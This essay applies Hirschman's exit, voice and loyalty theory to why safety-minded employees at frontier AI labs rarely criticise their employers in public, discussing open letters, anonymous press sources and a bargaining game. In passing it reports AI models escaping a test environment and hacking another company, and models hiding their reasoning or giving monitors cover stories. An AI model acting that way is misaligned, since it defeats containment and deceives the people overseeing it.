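# Exit, voice and loyalty as an account of why AI lab employees stay silent in public

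## Hirschman's theory of exit, voice and loyalty

Exit, voice and loyalty are the three parts of a theory about how people respond when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. The economist Albert Hirschman developed it for firms, voluntary organisations and states in *Exit, voice, and loyalty* (1970), and social scientists have since applied it to emigration, political parties, trade unions and personal relationships. It also bears on a puzzle at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies employ people who think advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and who want their employer to act on that (safety-minded staff, for short), yet these people often share their concerns only with colleagues and managers, not with the public. Hirschman's theory suggests explanations other than a lack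 of conviction, though it needs some changes before it can account for people who stay and say nothing.

### Exit and voice as signals

Hirschman assumed that every organisation's performance slips at some point, and asked what makes its managers notice and correct the problem. Customers may stop buying and members may leave, which he called exit, or they may stay and complain, which he called voice. He defined voice as any attempt to change a bad state of affairs instead of escaping from it, from faint grumbling to violent protest. His later dictionary entry for economists, *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve the relationship through communication.

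Managers learn different things from exit and voice. When customers or members leave, sales or membership falls, and managers who watch the figures look for the fault. The great attraction of exit is that nobody has to organise a campaign or write a letter, but this also means nobody tells managers what the fault is. If every customer leaves at the first disappointment, the firm collapses before it can respond, and if none do, it gets no warning. Hirschman thought the best case was a mix of alert customers who leave early and sluggish ones whose money keeps the firm running while it fixes the problem.

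People who use voice explain what is wrong. A driver who writes to a carmaker about the brakes tells the engineers where to look. Hirschman (1974), in a follow-up article with the same title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, contrasted this detail with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". But voice takes time, effort and sometimes money, and it achieves nothing unless somebody with authority listens.

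Exit can fail to alert management to a problem. Hirschman described dissatisfied customers who switch among equally poor suppliers, so that each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them. The same could happen among AI companies. If researchers unhappy about safety at one lab move to a second, while researchers unhappy at the second move to the first, both labs keep their headcount and neither management has a reason to ask what went wrong.

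### What counts as decline at a lab

Hirschman's standard examples are organisations whose quality nearly everyone agrees has fallen, such as a railway that loses freight or a school that teaches badly. A frontier lab can release better models every few months while some of its staff think it is getting worse, so "decline" at a lab means their growing disagreement with company policy. This is closer to Hirschman's meaning than it looks, because his account of loyalty already concerns a member whose disagreement with an organisation widens over time.

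Disagreement varies from person to person, so two colleagues can sit through the same release meeting and only one of them see any decline. It can also grow while company policy stays the same, if an employee comes to think the technology is more dangerous than she had supposed. Silence here means withholding a concern one actually has, so an employee who sees nothing wrong is not silent in this sense.

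Suppose a researcher thinks her lab spends too little time testing models before it releases them, and the testing period gets shorter with each release. Exit is resigning. Voice is anything she does to get the testing period lengthened, such as an objection in a meeting, a memo to the board, an open letter or a conversation with a reporter. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps her in the job because she expects the lab can still improve.

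Employees face a different choice from customers. Hirschman's dissatisfied customer usually weighs a rival product of known quality against the uncertain hope that the old one will improve. An employee often knows what staying is like and is less sure what will happen if she leaves. Her managers also have an authority over her that no firm has over its customers.

### Why the most concerned tend to leave first

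"A Special Difficulty in Combining Exit and Voice", the fourth chapter of the 1970 book, discusses why the Nigerian railways went on performing badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. By the usual economic reasoning, competition should have forced them to improve. Hirschman argued that the lorries had drawn off the customers who would have complained loudest, and that a state-backed railway could afford to lose their business. He made the same argument about state schools. When a school deteriorates, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools. Having fewer pupils may hurt the school very little, but it suffers a good deal from losing the parents who could have said exactly what was wrong.

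The most devoted customers can be the first to leave when a product's quality falls, even though they are the last to leave when its price rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a product costs 10, and that one customer values it at 12 and another, a connoisseur, at 20. A price rise of 3 drives away the first customer but not the connoisseur. Now suppose the price stays at 10 and the quality falls, which lowers the product's value by 1 for the first customer and by 11 for the connoisseur. The first customer stays, because the product is still worth 11 to them, but the connoisseur leaves, because it is now worth only 9. Hirschman called this the reversal phenomenon and gave it its own appendix. The effect is stronger when there is a better but more expensive alternative, because the connoisseur will gladly pay extra for it.

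In the lab, the researcher who cares most about testing loses the most each time it is cut. If she also has good offers elsewhere, she is likely to be among the first to resign. The colleagues who remain are, on average, people who minded the cuts less, so internal argument falls proportionally more than headcount. Managers then hear fewer objections and may conclude that the dispute is over. The next cut meets less resistance, so a single departure can lead to a cumulative decline in testing.

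Managers may even welcome the exit of their critics. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their political enemies to go into voluntary exile, because critics cause less trouble abroad. He concluded that a tight monopoly can sometimes protect quality better than mild competition does, because the people who would complain cannot leave.

Some early evidence supports the trade-off between exit and voice that this argument assumes. Hirschman reported a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, in which John Orbell and Toru Uno asked residents how they planned to deal with problems in their neighbourhoods. Black residents were more likely to choose political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas, which Hirschman explained by saying that housing segregation made it hard for them to move. He also cited a study of rural Italy in the decade before the First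 World War, which found that labour militancy and the socialist vote were high in provinces with little emigration and low in provinces with a lot. Both findings are correlations, and the Italian provinces also differed in land tenure. The findings show that people argue more where leaving is harder, but neither study compared those who left with those who stayed, so they do not show that the loudest people leave first.

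The effect may also be weaker at a lab than at a school. A parent who moves a child to another school solves the problem for that child, but a researcher who resigns over catastrophic risk is still exposed to it. Hirschman treated this kind of harm separately because nobody can escape it by leaving.

### Loyalty and the curve of rising voice

Hirschman used loyalty to explain why people use voice even where they could leave. If the people who care most always left at once, there would be little voice wherever exit was possible. By loyalty he meant an attachment that delays exit, though a loyal member may still complain loudly. She stays because she expects that the organisation can recover, through her own efforts or someone else's. He argued that the choice between voice and exit depends on how willing a member is to give up the certainty of leaving for an uncertain chance of improvement,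 and on how much influence she believes she has.

A little algebra makes the choice easier to follow (it is a simplification of Hirschman's reasoning, in different notation). Let *G* be what the researcher would gain if the lab changed its policy, *p* the chance that her speaking up brings the change about, and *c* what speaking costs her. Let *E* be what she would gain by simply leaving, and *L* the pain that her attachment adds to leaving. Then she prefers staying and speaking to leaving quietly when

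*pG* − *c* > *E* − *L*.

More loyalty means a larger *L*, and so a wider range of cases in which she stays.

In chapter 7 Hirschman drew the process as a curve, with the member's disagreement with the organisation on the horizontal axis and her use of voice on the vertical axis. The researcher begins on the left, raising small objections in meetings, and the curve climbs gently as the disagreement widens. When it passes the point at which a colleague with the same opinions but no attachment would resign, she stays unhappily and works harder to change the policy, so the curve steepens. Further along, she tells her manager that she will leave unless the testing period is restored. Hirschman treated this threat as a sudden addition to her voice, so the curve goes straight up. If the disagreement keeps widening, her loyalty eventually gives way and the curve ends when she leaves.

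The diagram also gives a measure of loyalty, which is the distance between the point where an unattached member would have left and the point where the loyal member does. Alternatively, the distance can be measured only to the point where she threatens to leave, which shows how much disagreement she will tolerate before she uses the possibility of leaving at all. Hirschman suspected that people who had found it hard to get in would behave differently as things got worse, and he included a design for an experiment on severe initiation in an appendix.

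In Hirschman's account, people are less willing to speak up when leaving is easy, but those who do speak up have more effect if they might leave. Voice is both likely and effective when exit is possible but not too easy or too tempting at the first sign of trouble. Loyalty helps to create that situation because it makes leaving painful without making it impossible. At an AI lab, the well-placed critic would be a researcher who has other offers but would hate to take them. Her threat to leave has to be credible, so her employer must believe that she would rather leave than stay and be ignored.

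Hirschman thought people could have influence even when they could not threaten to leave, although some game-theory versions of his model conclude otherwise. His examples were the nominations of Barry Goldwater by the Republicans in 1964 and George McGovern by the Democrats in 1972. The party members farthest from the political centre had no other party to go to, so on a simple bargaining view they should have been powerless. Instead, they fought especially hard because they could not go elsewhere, and they won the nomination.

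### Internal and public voice

Hirschman's list of the forms of voice includes petitions to the managers in charge, appeals to a higher authority and protests meant to stir up public opinion. He treated these as one category and did not systematically analyse how people choose among them. The choice seldom matters much for customers, since a carmaker, for example, cannot dismiss a customer for talking to a newspaper.

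An employee can voice disagreement internally, to colleagues, managers or the board, or publicly, to the press, legislators or the public, and the choice matters a great deal. An internal objection can be tentative, and the employee can withdraw it later without embarrassment. Managers can give way to it without seeming to lose, but they can also ignore it without anyone outside knowing. A public objection brings in people the company does not control, but it is hard to take back, and managers may treat it as disloyalty even when the employee meant it loyally. A researcher who still gets a hearing inside the lab may hold back in public to avoid losing it.

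This distinction partly explains the opening puzzle. The vertical axis of Hirschman's diagram measures internal and public voice together, so a researcher can be far up the steep part of the curve, objecting every week and close to threatening resignation, while her public voice is zero. Her public silence is therefore no evidence of whether she is objecting internally. Outsiders see only public voice, so a company with fierce internal arguments looks to them much like one where everyone agrees.

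### Corrections to the theory

Hirschman made some of the most useful corrections to his theory himself. In the book, he assumed that people lost nothing by leaving unless they were loyal. By 1974, he thought he had taken this too much for granted. A firm that has spent time and money teaching a supplier to make a specialised part loses that investment if it changes suppliers, however it feels about the current one. He compared this to marriage, where each partner would have to start from scratch with somebody new. A researcher who has spent four years learning one lab's systems is in a similar position, so her staying is, by itself, poor evidence that she is loyal.

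Hirschman had also treated voice as a chore. The American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, persuaded him that this was sometimes wrong. People who take part in a cause they believe in can experience the effort as a reward, the next best thing to getting the policy they want. He inferred that voice would be strongest where the public interest is at stake. He wrote that customers who dislike the look of a car will buy another make, but will speak up about safety problems. He also argued that voice is more useful than exit when providers do not yet know how to provide a service well, as in day care or psychiatry, because detailed complaints help to educate them and exit does not.

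AI safety fits both descriptions, because it concerns the public and the companies are still working out how to do it. On Hirschman's reasoning, lab employees should therefore speak up often, which makes their public silence harder to explain. Hirschman gave part of an explanation in the 1974 article. A safer policy benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each person is tempted to leave the effort to others. Hirschman argued that people who seem apathetic are often strongly interested but expect somebody else to act. Worried employees at a lab can likewise each stay silent because they expect a colleague to speak.

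The political philosopher Brian Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, objected that Hirschman had presented exit and voice as a single choice, when members decide separately whether to leave and whether to speak. An employee can stay and speak, stay and keep quiet, leave without a word (a quiet exit), or leave and say publicly why (a noisy exit). The original theory concentrates on staying to speak and leaving quietly, but the other two combinations are at least as important at an AI lab.

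Hirschman came to accept much of this. The dictionary entry describes exit and voice as "not mutually exclusive". In a 1993 essay he acknowledged that exit had set off voice in East Germany in 1989, when the growing number of people leaving the country drove many who wanted to remain into the streets to demand change. Resignations from a lab could in principle do the same by showing worried colleagues that they are not alone, instead of just leaving fewer critics inside, as the argument in chapter 4 would lead one to expect.

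Hirschman's theory did not fully account for the employee who stays and keeps quiet. In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), he called exit and voice the two main "activist reactions" to discontent, a term that leaves out anyone who does nothing. In the early 1980s, researchers on relationships and on job dissatisfaction, among them Caryl Rusbult and colleagues and Dan Farrell, added a fourth response, neglect. An employee who responds with neglect stays in the job but turns up late, puts in less effort and stops caring how the work comes out. In their scheme, exit and voice are active responses, and loyalty and neglect are passive ones. Voice and loyalty help the relationship, while exit and neglect harm it.

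In the four-response scheme, "harmful" refers to the tie between employee and employer, so a resignation from a lab can count as harmful and still do the world some good. More confusingly, the scheme changes the meaning of loyalty. Hirschman's loyal member complains more as things get worse, while the scheme's loyal employee waits patiently and hopes. A researcher who has stopped commenting on release plans might be waiting or might have given up, and the two look the same from the outside.

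Loyalty was the part of the theory that critics liked least. Barry called it an "ad hoc equation-filler", a term Hirschman could use to account for almost any result. It could explain both why members have the patience to stay and protest and why they stay and say nothing. Part of the trouble is that loyalty is an attitude that may affect whether people leave or speak, so it cannot be a third option alongside those actions. A quarter of a century later, Dowding, John, Mergoupis and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, surveyed the research and judged its results somewhat disappointing given how perceptive the original idea was. They blamed the scheme for being more complicated than it looks. They argued that researchers must separate the different aspects of exit, of voice and of the foundations of loyalty before they can make testable predictions.

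The objection is a good one. In the inequality above, loyalty appears only as *L*, a cost of leaving, so it can explain why the researcher has not resigned. Once she has decided to stay, *L* drops out, and she speaks only if the likely benefit of speaking, *pG*, is greater than the cost, *c*. A very loyal employee who thinks that nobody will listen, or that the punishment will be severe, stays and says nothing. Internal and public voice also have separate values of *p* and *c*, so the same person can find it worth arguing with her manager but not worth answering a reporter.

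## What current employees say in public and what they leave out

Current employees of the frontier labs have warned publicly in large numbers, many of them by name, that AI may soon develop faster than anyone can control. Hundreds have also objected to their companies' military contracts. They have said far less in public about how their own companies train, test and release models.

### Two joint statements

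In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (June 2024) asked the leading AI companies for four changes to the rules and practices that kept staff quiet. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk (non-disparagement clauses), or punish such criticism by withholding money an employee has already earned. They should provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, and let current and former staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stay protected. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed.

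Two years later, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) addressed the US government instead, asking it to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted to be able to slow down if AI systems began to automate AI research and progress outran human control.

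The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) breaks down the signatories by company in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the day of publication, when it had 1,134 entries.

| | *A Right to Warn* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 4 June 2024 | 28 July 2026 |
| Addressed to | AI companies | US government |
| Signatories | 13 | 1,134 on the first day, later 1,171 and more |
| By company | OpenAI 11, Google DeepMind 2 | Anthropic 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62, others 18 |
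| Current staff | 5 (38%) | Very nearly all |
| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) on the first day |
| Executives | None | Anthropic's chief executive and four other co-founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; OpenAI's chief research officer; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer |

("Very nearly all" because the list includes a few oddities, such as a consultant to Anthropic.)

The four current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024 all did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. In 2026, 272 current OpenAI employees signed by name. Nanda signed again, and so did William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had signed in 2024 as former OpenAI employees and by then worked at Anthropic.

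Several things had changed at once, so this is not a measure of growing courage. A week before the second statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The request was also milder and had a different target. Most importantly, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An Anthropic employee who signed was therefore agreeing with her chief executive in public, which is hardly voice in Hirschman's sense.

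Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an opposing view on the same day, arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised regulation was the greater danger. Meta's chief scientist and 61 colleagues had signed anyway, 51 of the 62 by name. So some employees will contradict their chief executive in public on industry-wide policy.

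An anonymous signature is weak evidence that an employee fears their employer. At Anthropic, 128 of the 533 signatories (24%) withheld their names from a statement that their chief executive had signed. They can hardly have feared punishment for agreeing with him, but they may have wanted to avoid online abuse or keep future employers from finding their names on a petition. The share was 35% at Google, which had not endorsed the statement, but only 18% at Meta. Meta's low figure does not show that its employees felt safe, because those who feared Zuckerberg's reaction may not have signed at all.

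Most employees did not sign the open letter. Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, figures the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They are rough because Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn, and they include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers.

### Criticism of one's own employer

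The comparison suggests that employees will readily ask a government to act on the whole industry but seldom criticise a particular decision of their own company. The comments that signatories attached to *Pacing the Frontier* fit this pattern. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that no single actor would leave, and others blamed competition, commercial pressure or "the labs". A rare exception in akrolsmir's copy is Swante Scholz of Google, who worried that "my company" was contributing to the race.

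Even the 2024 signatories gave few specifics. They criticised confidentiality rules and the companies' financial incentives, but they named no model that a company should have held back. The technology newsletter Platformer complained about this at the time in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had given the *New York Times* one example: some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer acknowledged that the confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. An open letter did criticise a specific decision, OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former employees among its signatories.

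But there are large counterexamples, and the best concern military use. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. More than 100 Google AI employees then wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits, according to The Decoder. Employees of Google and OpenAI also published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies' leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. When it had about 450 signatures, nearly 400 of them from Google, Engadget reported that roughly half the signatories had given their names and that all were verified current employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the total was close to 900 by 10 March.

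The open letter concerned a decision the companies had yet to make. OpenAI then signed a contract with the Pentagon, and some of its staff openly criticised the deal. The research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote that he did not think "this deal was worth it", in a post that nearly 500,000 people saw, according to Fortune (2026). Leo Gao, who works on aligning powerful models with human intentions, questioned whether the contract's safeguards were robust, according to a separate Fortune report (2026). Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 for reasons the two sides dispute, said she wanted independent lawyers to examine the revised wording. McLaughlin also said he was "incredibly proud to work somewhere where people can speak their mind", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

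Google's employees went further in April, when more than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. They argued that Google would have no way to see what the military did with its models on classified networks cut off from the internet (The Next Web, *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*). Google signed the deal anyway. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it and called the result "Shameful" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Turner seems to have gone public only after internal voice had failed. Outside the main labs, more than 1,000 Amazon employees had already warned that their company's AI plans would damage democracy, jobs and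 the environment (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*).

The simple distinction fails because hundreds of current employees, many of them named and some senior, have criticised a particular decision of their own employer. A weaker form of it holds. Gizmodo noted that vice presidents and department heads at OpenAI signed a different letter, which asked the Pentagon to withdraw the supply-chain label from Anthropic. When OpenAI announced its contract, 96 of its employees had signed the letter to their own leaders, compared with 330 for the endorsed statement in July.

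Whether current employees criticise a lab in public seems to depend more on the subject of the criticism than on its target. It is fairly easy to find named, current employees who object to a military contract, but much harder to find any who say that their lab tested a particular model too briefly or should not have trained it, although such decisions are closer to what safety-minded staff fear most. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, wrote that AI could cause human extinction within a few years, but he attributed the belief to "AI developers" in general. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), citing CNN, quotes a post in which Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast". Marks's colleague Evan Hubinger came closest to an exception when he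 conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

One reason may be that the facts of the military dispute were public. Newspapers had reported the contracts, so an employee could attack the terms without revealing anything. An employee who wants to say that safety testing was too short usually has to reveal how long it was.

### Anonymous speech through the press

Employees who will not criticise their lab under their own names sometimes do so anonymously through a reporter. This is also public voice, and it includes much of what signed letters leave out.

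Mills (2026) reported on the news site Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their company could safely release its strongest internal models. Her article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a cover story. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

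Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Four months earlier, some of the same executives had signed *Pacing the Frontier* alongside their staff. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

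This is the best evidence that some employees have concerns they don't voice in public. If all the sources had agreed with their employers, or had no view, they would have had nothing to tell a reporter. It is much weaker evidence of how common those concerns are. Two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the two workforces, some of the sources worked outside the companies, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a journalist.

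Axios reporters had been hearing similar things for months. In August, a source told them of "a lot of real concern internally" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). A month later, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened. In the same article, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express their fear privately. If he is right, even people who speak publicly leave out how afraid they are.

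Talking to a reporter anonymously lowers an employee's cost of speaking, *c* in the earlier inequality, because the company may never learn who spoke. It probably also lowers *p*, the chance that speaking changes anything. Readers cannot judge how much an unnamed source knows, and managers can tell themselves that the complaint comes from a few malcontents. Worried colleagues also cannot find the source and join her, as they could if she had signed a letter.

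### Why signatures arrive together

Joint letters can spread quickly, and the usual explanation is a threshold model, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed in 1978 for riots, strikes and similar behaviour. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will.

Suppose that ten researchers at a lab all agree with a letter. One will sign even if nobody else has. Two will sign once there are 2 signatures, and the other seven need 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 respectively. The first researcher signs, but nobody else does, because they all need at least 2 earlier signatures. Now suppose that the lab's chief scientist, who is not one of the ten, signs too. The total is now 2, so the two researchers who were waiting for that number sign and bring it to 4. The researchers who need 3 and 4 then sign, and this continues until all ten have signed. The letter ends up with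 eleven names instead of one, although none of the ten researchers has changed her mind about AI.

The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. When people hide their opinions, each of them underestimates how many others agree, so a regime can look secure until shortly before it falls. Similarly, an outsider who counted signatures among the ten researchers would conclude either that the lab had one worried employee or that everyone was worried, depending on what the chief scientist did.

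Hirschman's point about leaving the effort to others implies the opposite, since every signature gives the rest less reason to add their own. Which effect is stronger depends on what deters people from signing. Writing a long memo takes effort, and there is little point in writing the fortieth. Signing a letter takes a minute, and the main deterrent is the risk of standing out, which falls as the list grows. A longer list is also more likely to have some effect. In the earlier inequality, more signatures lower *c* and raise *p*.

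The organisers of these letters seem to have understood this. In "We Will Not Be Divided" they wrote that the Pentagon's strategy of playing companies against each other "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). They also let people sign anonymously after verification, so that a nervous employee could add to the total without standing out. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* to help establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a one-sentence warning about extinction, had the same stated purpose.

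The growth of the lists is consistent with thresholds but does not prove them. The military letter went from about 225 signatures to nearly 900 in around two weeks. That might be a cascade, or people who would have signed anyway might just have taken that long to hear about it. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared and 1,224 when thezvi wrote about it the next day, so nearly all the signing happened before the letter was public.

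Thresholds may also explain why a company would care about its internal mailing lists. An employee who cannot see that others have signed a letter behaves as if they had not, however low her threshold is. A former Google employee told Nolan that Google shut down many of its internal lists and its internal social network after staff protests in 2018 forced it to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. A current DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues did not know the 2026 letter existed.

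### Explanations other than suppression

An outsider who hears nothing from an employee cannot assume that she is holding back a concern because speaking is costly or useless.

An employee who stays silent may agree with the company. When OpenAI's staff argued over the Pentagon contract, some defended it, and Briefly's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying* quotes a comment that the contract's terms probably gave more protection than Anthropic's earlier contract had. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, which is hard to reconcile with a workforce that silently resents the company. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed *Pacing the Frontier* but wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

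Ordinary commercial discretion probably also explains a good deal of the silence. Engineers at carmakers and drug companies don't usually discuss unreleased products with reporters, and people don't generally take this as a sign of fear. *A Right to Warn* accepted that trade secrets deserve protection. But discretion explains only some kinds of silence. It gives an employee a reason not to reveal test results, but much less reason not to criticise a policy her company has already published. If discretion were the main cause, employees would be equally quiet about confidential matters that reflect well on the company, and they would speak freely once the facts were public. The argument over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, whose terms were partly public, fits the second prediction.

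A researcher who explains exactly how a model escaped its test environment, or how it could help someone make a virus, may help the next attacker. This is a good reason to withhold methods, but a poor reason to withhold judgements such as "we released this model too early", which give an attacker nothing to work with. An employee with this worry should also be willing to brief a regulator privately, so if a lab's staff avoid officials as well as reporters, they must have some other reason for their silence.

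Outsiders most often overlook that employees may stay silent because they doubt the public demand is wise. An employee can think that AI may well kill everyone and still think that a given petition would make matters worse. Three employees' silence about earlier demands reflected such doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google signed *Pacing the Frontier* while warning that a careless attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted governments with such powerful technology. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, called it the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", which implies that the earlier ones had not (thezvi reprints the post).

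Doubt of this kind could also innocently explain why employees address governments more readily than their own managers. According to Fortune (2026), Marks said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Someone who believes that a lab which slows down alone will only let a worse one take the lead has no reason to demand that her own lab do so, but has good reason to ask for rules that bind them all. This explanation works less well for smaller measures, such as longer testing or a more honest incident report, which a lab could adopt and still compete.

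The organisers chose wording that doubters could accept. thezvi argued that they had put about as much into the statement as they could without losing important signatories, partly by asking for preparation instead of a slowdown and leaving the threat of extinction implicit. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, objected that this was still "softpedaling". Both can be right, but the compromise means the signatures show only the least that the signatories believe.

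Better evidence could separate these explanations. A confidential survey would show whether employees privately agree with their company, if they trusted the survey. If they don't trust it, researchers can use a list experiment. They show half the staff four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus "my company releases models before they are safe". They ask each person only how many of the statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% agree with the added statement, and nobody has had to admit to it individually.

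Petitions offer another test of why employees stay quiet. If they stay quiet because they doubt the demand, a milder request should attract more signatures whatever their employer thinks of it. If they stay quiet out of fear, their employer's approval should sharply increase signatures even if the request stays the same. *Pacing the Frontier* made a mild request and also won the approval of two large employers, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. The gap between Anthropic's 9.8% and Google DeepMind's 1.9% might reflect Anthropic's endorsement, or equally whom Anthropic hires.

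Statements from former employees are perhaps the most useful evidence available, because resigning should remove only some of the reasons for silence. People who leave should no longer fear dismissal or hope to keep influence inside the company, though they may still agree with it, be bound by a confidentiality agreement or worry about revealing dangerous information. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee. After he quit in the autumn, he argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Coxon had signed the same mild statement six weeks before he resigned and accused the industry of gambling with everyone's lives.

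Both became blunter after they left, which suggests that something about the job had restrained them. But their opinions may also have changed, since people often resign because their views have hardened, and the summer's incidents gave them reason to change their minds. A fairer test would be whether employees who leave for unrelated reasons, such as a move abroad or a sick parent, also begin to say more.

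## A bargaining model of when employees speak and companies listen

An employee deciding whether to object has to guess how her managers will react, and their reaction depends partly on what they think she will do if they ignore her. The inequality in the first section left this out by treating *p*, the chance that speaking changes anything, as a fixed number. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can explain what determines *p*. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned Hirschman's theory into a game between a citizen and a government. The game applies to an employee and a company with little change.

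### The moves and the payoffs

The game starts just after the company has done something the employee dislikes, such as shortening the testing period. She has lost a benefit and the company has gained one, each worth 1, which is the unit for measuring everything else in the game. She can leave, stay silent or speak. If she speaks, the company either restores the longer testing period or ignores her. If it ignores her, she leaves or stays, and the game ends.

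The payoffs depend on three more numbers:

- *c* is what speaking costs her, including effort and any punishment. It is always above 0.
- *E* is what she gets by leaving, compared with staying and putting up with the change, which counts as 0.
- *L* is what the company gains by keeping her, and is also above 0. (In the first section *L* stood for the pain of leaving. Here that pain is already subtracted from *E*.)

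| What happens | Employee gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She speaks and the company responds | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She speaks, the company ignores her and she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She speaks, the company ignores her and she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

Clark and colleagues call the silent option "loyalty", but their loyal citizen stays because she can't do any better, not because she feels attached. They also count neglect as a kind of exit, so an employee who keeps her job but stops putting in effort has exited in their sense.

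### Solving the game backwards

We can solve a game like this by starting with the last move. By then the employee has borne *c* and can't undo it, so she leaves if *E* is above 0 and stays if it isn't.

The company can predict her choice. If *E* is 0 or less, she will stay even if ignored, so the company gets 1 + *L* by ignoring her and only *L* by responding. It ignores her however valuable she is. If *E* is above 0, she will leave if ignored, so the company gets 1 by ignoring her and *L* by responding. The company therefore responds only if *E* is above 0 and *L* is above 1.

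Her first move depends on how the company would respond. If it would give way, she gets 1 − *c* by speaking and *E* by leaving, so she speaks only if *E* is below 1 − *c* (if they are equal, she is indifferent). If it would ignore her, she only loses *c* by speaking, so she leaves at once if *E* is above 0 and otherwise says nothing.

In this game, people have influence only if they can credibly threaten to leave and the company depends on them. Hirschman thought that people who couldn't leave could still have influence, like the supporters of Goldwater and McGovern. Clark and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different assumptions. Hirschman assumed that the decline was accidental and that managers would want to fix it if they knew about it, whereas in the game the company made the change on purpose and knows that some people dislike it.

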